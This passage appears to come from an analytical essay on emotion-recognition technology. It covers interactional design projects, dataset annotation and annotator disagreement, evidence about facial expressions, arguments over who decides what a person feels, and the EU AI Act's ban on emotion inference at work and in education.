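Affector could still have failed in ways that an outsider would recognise. The two friends might have stopped looking at it after a month, or talked about the video effects but never about each other. One might have decided from a dark, jagged picture that the other was angry, and kept away on a day when company would have helped. A simple check would be to replace the live picture with an old recording on some days, with both users' prior agreement. If they found the recording just as revealing, the link would be working as a conversation piece, and they would be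 learning nothing from it about each other's day.

Passing this test would show only that a system works among friends. The evaluation of eMoto also recruited friends who knew each other's emotional lives well, and EmoteMail works best for a recipient who already knows the sender's face. Such people least need a computer's help to understand one another. A nurse meeting a patient for the first time has no shared history to draw on, and a patient who has trouble speaking may not be able to provide the missing background.

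*affect from information to interaction* (2011), a blog post of reading notes, quotes a later argument by Sengers and her collaborators that designing for very particular people need not limit a system's appeal, because the resulting richness gives others something to adapt to their own purposes. Novels arguably work this way, but office video links do only if other people adopt them. Two friends can at least show that people can think about emotion using a system that has no model of it. Boehner and colleagues claim little more than this when they say they are offering designers a choice.

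### Giving the machine a part

Sengers later moved away from the strict division of labour in Affector, where the computer distorts the picture and people supply the emotion. *Freaky* (Leahu and Sengers, 2014) presents a system for "performing hybrid human-machine emotion", which *Freaky: Collaborative Enactments of Emotion* (2015) describes as a mobile device that collaborates with its users in enacting emotion. Leahu and Sengers drew on feminist philosophy of science, which other researchers in the field had mostly used to understand users. They wanted to show that it could also lead to new designs.

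The idea has a precedent in *Experience as Interpretation*, which imagined AI systems as an "alien presence" whose odd interpretations of human activity would give people a fresh view of it. But the idea is hard to reconcile with the 2007 paper. Affector's designers could say that their software made no claims about anyone's feelings, whereas designers who give a machine a part in producing an emotion are responsible for what it contributes.

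### What designers build for care

*From Regulation to Support* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how these approaches have fared in care settings, such as dementia care. It reviews 53 studies in which researchers tried out technology meant to influence or support people's emotions. The reviewers found the studies by searching the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, in July 2024. Because they selected only studies with that aim, the review cannot show how common the aim is in the field as a whole.

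Both views are visible in existing systems. Some systems infer emotions from the face, voice or bodily signals, much as FAIM did, without any action from the user. Others ask people to label their own feelings, as Miro's survey did, and these records can help patients and carers talk to each other. Virtual-reality gardens that symbolise healing, and cushions that play sounds when touched, depend less on identifying a feeling.

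Twelve of the studies aimed to reduce negative or intense feelings, and seven to increase positive feelings or motivation. Liu and colleagues see in these goals a tendency to treat socially unwelcome emotions as illnesses. They point out that sadness can help people grieve and that frustration can push patients to stand up for themselves, and they propose "emotion support" as an alternative to regulation. This is a fair warning, although someone with severe anxiety may want it reduced. The review mainly classifies studies by their stated goals, so it does not show that support works better than regulation.

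All twelve studies that tried to reduce negative feelings reported promising results, but users' accounts were more mixed. One device calmed anxiety by slowly stroking the wearer, but in competitive situations the stroking came across as consolation and made people feel weak. The emotional meaning of the touch depended on the setting, much as the interactional view would predict. In another study, changing the appearance of their negative feelings in virtual reality helped people manage difficult states but did not make them clearer about what they were feeling.

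## What the argument means for emotion-recognition AI

Emotion-recognition AI has grown far more capable since FAIM sorted people into seven states, but engineers still build and test it in much the same order. The critique applies to only some of their steps.

### From a voice to a percentage

A program meant to detect angry customers on a telephone line, for example, cuts the voice signal into short pieces and measures features of each one. Salah and El Ali (2025), in *Affective User Interfaces*, list loudness and pitch among the usual features. For a face, the software finds landmarks such as the corners of the mouth and estimates which muscles have moved. Newer neural networks learn many of the features themselves.

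People called annotators then label a set of examples as angry or calm. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. Given a new call, the program scores every label on its list and reports the one with the highest score, such as "angry, 92%". A general-purpose model such as Google's Gemini can answer a question about a recording without this special training, but anyone testing it still needs annotators' labels to compare its answers with.

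The 92% is easy to misread. It is a forecast of a label: if the program is well calibrated, annotators will have chosen "angry" for about 92 of every 100 recordings that get this score. *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* (Shen, 2026) describes an art installation that exaggerates the confusion on purpose. The installation's software estimates the probability that a person is standing in front of the camera, and the screen shows that percentage next to the word "Happy".

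Boehner and colleagues object to treating the labels as facts about the caller, not to the recording or the calculations. Salah and El Ali rank objective measurements, such as bodily responses, first among the sources of ground truth for recognisers, followed by experts and then crowd workers. Their ranking leaves out the person's own account, although they discuss self-report elsewhere. An expert may spend an hour coding one minute of facial video and still have only visible behaviour to judge from.

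Engineers have known about this gap since at least 2004, when *Detecting User Engagement in Everyday Conversations* warned that a speaker and a listener, or two listeners, may disagree about the emotion in an utterance. This makes emotion recognition harder to test than recognising objects in pictures, where the right answer is usually clear.

### Actors and patients

Boehner and colleagues cite *How to find trouble in communication* (Batliner, Fischer and colleagues, 2003) as evidence that frustration detectors do well on actors in the laboratory and poorly on real callers. The study compares acted speech, read speech and the speech of volunteers who believed they were making appointments with a working machine, while a hidden experimenter controlled its replies. The closer the setting came to real life, the less reliably the melody and rhythm of the voice indicated emotion. But the study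 did not test real callers, because even the volunteers in the most realistic setting had no real appointment to make.

One volunteer's reply shows part of the difficulty, because a single label for the whole reply would misdescribe much of it. When the machine failed to understand her, she said in an ordinary voice that she did not understand either. She then started to propose Tuesday, talked herself out of it, and finally gave a date with exaggerated clarity.

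In a questionnaire afterwards, volunteers said they had been slightly frustrated at first and then really annoyed, but had not tried to show it because they thought they were talking to a computer. Annoyance that people don't try to show is hard for a recogniser to detect. The answers are also a problem for the view that people work out what they feel by expressing it, since these people seem to have been annoyed with nobody to express it to. A defender of that view could reply that the questionnaire prompted them to call it annoyance. Batliner and colleagues proposed looking for trouble in the conversation instead of particular emotions, using signs such as repetition as well as the voice. Picard's group had made a similar change when it turned from naming emotions to detecting frustration.

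*Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, November 2026) provides better evidence, using recordings of real follow-up calls that an automated voice agent made to eye patients. Most of the team work for Ufonia, which supplied the recordings. Three annotators labelled 150 patient replies, half of them frustrated, and the team compared these with 150 acted replies of similar length.

Across three AI models, accuracy was about eight points lower on the patients than on the actors, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The plausible range is wide, from just under one point to nearly sixteen. Reducing the actors' recordings to telephone quality made little difference, so the phone line probably didn't cause the drop. The drop matters, but it is milder than the collapse the 2007 paper describes.

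Short replies were a bigger problem. About 59% of the patients' replies were one or two words long, compared with 13% in the full acted collection. Two patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", and the annotators heard frustration in only one of them. In a larger set of 30 calls, models given only the transcript detected three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 23 when it was given the audio and told to attend to the delivery, but only four when the instructions were neutral. A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did slightly worse overall with the audio than with the transcript.

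The voice evidently carries something that the words leave out. But the annotators could listen to the surrounding conversation, while the models got each reply alone in the main tests. Some of what the annotators called frustration may therefore have been in the exchange, where the interactional account would locate it, for example when a patient answered the same question for the third time. The labels also record what three listeners heard, since nobody asked the patients how they felt at each reply.

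### What a scowl is evidence of

In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that a scowl means anger and a smile means happiness. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that angry people often do something else with their faces, and people also scowl when they are not angry. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the review, also titled *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, mentions technology companies, schools and federal agents among those who rely on the research that the review questions.

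In *Context Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, the psychologist who led the review, gives the example of a close-up of a woman's face that seems to show one emotion until the reader learns that it is Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Barrett also distrusts the older experiments. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI* explains that researchers would tell people a cousin had just died and ask what face they would make, which encourages a stereotypical sad face.

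The strongest evidence on the other side is probably *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, a 2021 *Nature* paper by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues. They used neural networks to look for 16 facial expressions in about six million videos from 144 countries, and compared the expressions with what was going on in each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. About 70% of the pattern linking expressions to situations held across 12 regions of the world. This makes it hard to believe that each culture invents its expressions from scratch. However, they did not ask anyone in the videos what they felt, so the study links expressions only to situations. The networks also learned the expressions from raters in one country, India.

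The two results are compatible. A weak link between faces and situations can show up very clearly across millions of videos and still be a poor guide to one person at a particular moment.

Barrett's review also does not establish that people create emotion through interaction. Anger could be a definite state even if facial expressions are a poor guide to it. An infection, similarly, is a definite condition, even though fever is a poor guide to which infection a patient has and some infected patients have no fever.

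Barrett also holds a stronger view, the theory of constructed emotion, which needs separate support. According to *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii, 2026), the theory holds that the brain constantly predicts what the body will need, and that feelings arise as a rough summary of the body's state. The brain then uses concepts that people share to sort these feelings into categories such as anger or fear. Nomura and colleagues simulated part of this process with two software agents, each managing an energy level and a temperature. As the agents exchanged symbols, they came to prefer similar bodily states and settled on shared meanings for the symbols.

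The simulation shows that the theory is clear enough to program, but not that people work this way. Even in Barrett's theory, each case of anger happens in someone's brain, and culture supplies the category. Boehner and colleagues go further and place emotion in the interaction between people. Evidence about scowls can't settle whether they are right.

### Forty labels and ten annotators

Picard had warned that her eight-way classifier had no way to output "none of these". The obvious fix is a longer list of emotions. In *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) built a test with 40 categories, including bitterness, longing, doubt and intoxication. They used GPT-4 to extract emotion words from the 946-page *Handbook of Emotions* and grouped the words with help from psychologists. They used image generators to make faces from written descriptions. Psychology experts rated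 2,500 of the faces for all 40 emotions, with four experts per face.

The experts agreed very little. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, pairs of experts averaged 0.20. A related measure was 0.58 for elation and slightly below zero for interest and concentration. The team's own model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. The team calls this human-expert-level performance, but that is a low standard here. The faces are also artificial, so nobody's actual feelings could show which expert was right. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o mostly did much worse, but the team ran its tests in spring 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

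Schuhmann and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend estimating a spread of plausible emotions instead of a single correct one. But for one of their training sets, they kept an image as a positive example only if three annotators in a row saw the intended emotion. Of 19,999 images, 11,018 passed the first two rounds. Boehner and colleagues criticised similar selection in laboratory work.

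In a hypothetical example, ten annotators label a photograph of a man. Five say he is annoyed, three say he is concentrating and two say he is sad. A developer who keeps only the most common label stores "annoyed" and discards the other five votes. A program trained on many such labels may give this face a score of 95% for "annoyed". That score may be well calibrated, if "annoyed" is the stored label for 95% of the faces that receive it. But half the annotators did not choose that label, and 31 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators disagree.

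The label also depends on which annotators happen to be chosen. Suppose the split exactly matches the whole population of possible annotators, so that 50% would say annoyed, 30% concentrating and 20% sad. In about a third of new panels of ten drawn at random, "annoyed" would tie for first place or lose.

The developer could instead train the program on all the votes and have it report the split of 50, 30 and 20. This would be an improvement, and it would answer the complaint that recognisers hide ambiguity. But the man might say he was frightened because he had just felt a pain in his chest. Neither output measured that fear. The 95% score was good evidence of which label the developer had stored, and the split was good evidence of what strangers would say.

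With more context, such as the man's words and heart rate, a program might have had a better chance of guessing that something was wrong. Salah and El Ali cite a review of nearly a hundred systems that combined several kinds of signal. It found that combining them helped, though less with natural behaviour than with acted behaviour. Current language models can also use a whole conversation and a good deal of knowledge about manners and customs. This weakens the charge that recognisers must ignore culture, but it does not settle whose interpretation should prevail when the program and the person disagree.

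### Who has the last word

The 2007 paper closes by asking who gets to decide what a person feels, and treats that question as more important than a computer's accuracy. A study of a call centre, *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), describes a fairly harmless case in which software warned staff about customers' tone. One worker complained that it went only by volume and mistook normal voices for a bad attitude. Most of the staff ignored the warnings because they could hear the customers for themselves, but a manager who saw only the warnings couldn't check them that way.

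*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) argues from the limits of measurement that the person concerned should have the final say on what an emotion means. The paper defines that meaning as the spread of labels that a population of annotators would assign under fixed instructions, such as the 50, 30 and 20 above. Adding annotators makes the estimate of the spread more certain but doesn't reduce the spread to a single label. With few annotators and many possible labels, nobody can estimate the spread for a single case very precisely. A program's high confidence is therefore not evidence that it has recovered the meaning.

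Inoshita then adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on a quantity it cannot, in principle, recover. A kitchen scale marked in grams, for example, cannot settle a dispute about half a gram. Inoshita gives the final say to the person who has the feeling, because that person knows most about its context and because a wrong label from outside can distort how people understand themselves. This authority is procedural, so people can have it without being infallible about their own feelings. Inoshita calls it affective sovereignty, a name R. S. Kim had already given to an ethical version of the idea.

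The statistical part of the argument does not support its conclusion. Even if the labels never converge on one, researchers can measure their spread, and with enough annotators they could estimate it as precisely as they liked. Similarly, a thousand tosses of a fair coin will show that it is close to fair, even though the next toss remains unpredictable. The limit described as "in principle" therefore depends on how many annotators a project can afford. Inoshita also proves that small panels tend to understate disagreement, but this is easy to correct for one of the paper's two measures. The share of pairs of annotators who disagree, 31 out of 45 in the example, is right on average for any panel of two or more.

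A deeper problem is that observers can agree about what a person feels and still be wrong. Inoshita allows a system some limited authority where observers' disagreement is negligible. But Parkinson's disease can make a face almost still, so strangers may all agree that a woman with the disease looks bored when she is enjoying herself. The argument would then give her little protection from a system that wrongly labels her bored.

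These objections do not affect Inoshita's other two reasons. The woman with Parkinson's knows things about her afternoon that the strangers do not, and she will suffer if her doctor or family treat her as bored. Neither reason depends on how annotators vote, so the case for her authority is stronger without the statistics.

That authority need not include a veto over what other people do. If a patient says "fine" in a strained voice, a nurse can call back to check without writing "frustrated" in the record. Michael and colleagues similarly want their agent to probe further when an answer sounds strained. Inoshita proposes letting people see which emotion a system has attributed to them, and with what confidence, and then correct or reject it. This would work well enough between a patient and a careful nurse, but it would help an employee less if their manager had already seen the score.

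### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Inoshita points out that such rules govern where emotion AI may operate but don't settle who decides what an emotion means where the technology is legal.

Recital 44 of the Act gives several reasons for the ban. One is doubt about the science, because expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations and even within one person. The recital lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues had identified in 2019. The other reasons are the systems' intrusiveness, the risk of discrimination, and the imbalance of power at work and in education. A more accurate recogniser would therefore remove only part of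 the case for the ban. The concern with power resembles the question that closes the 2007 paper, but the recital cites no scholars, and the resemblance is not evidence that legislators took the idea from that paper.

The ban also has limits. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data such as the face or voice, so the ban does not cover software that infers an employee's mood only from the wording of emails. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions under the Act, although both are among EmoNet-Face's 40 categories. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban stops a call centre from using voice recognition to track anger in its workers, but not in its customers.
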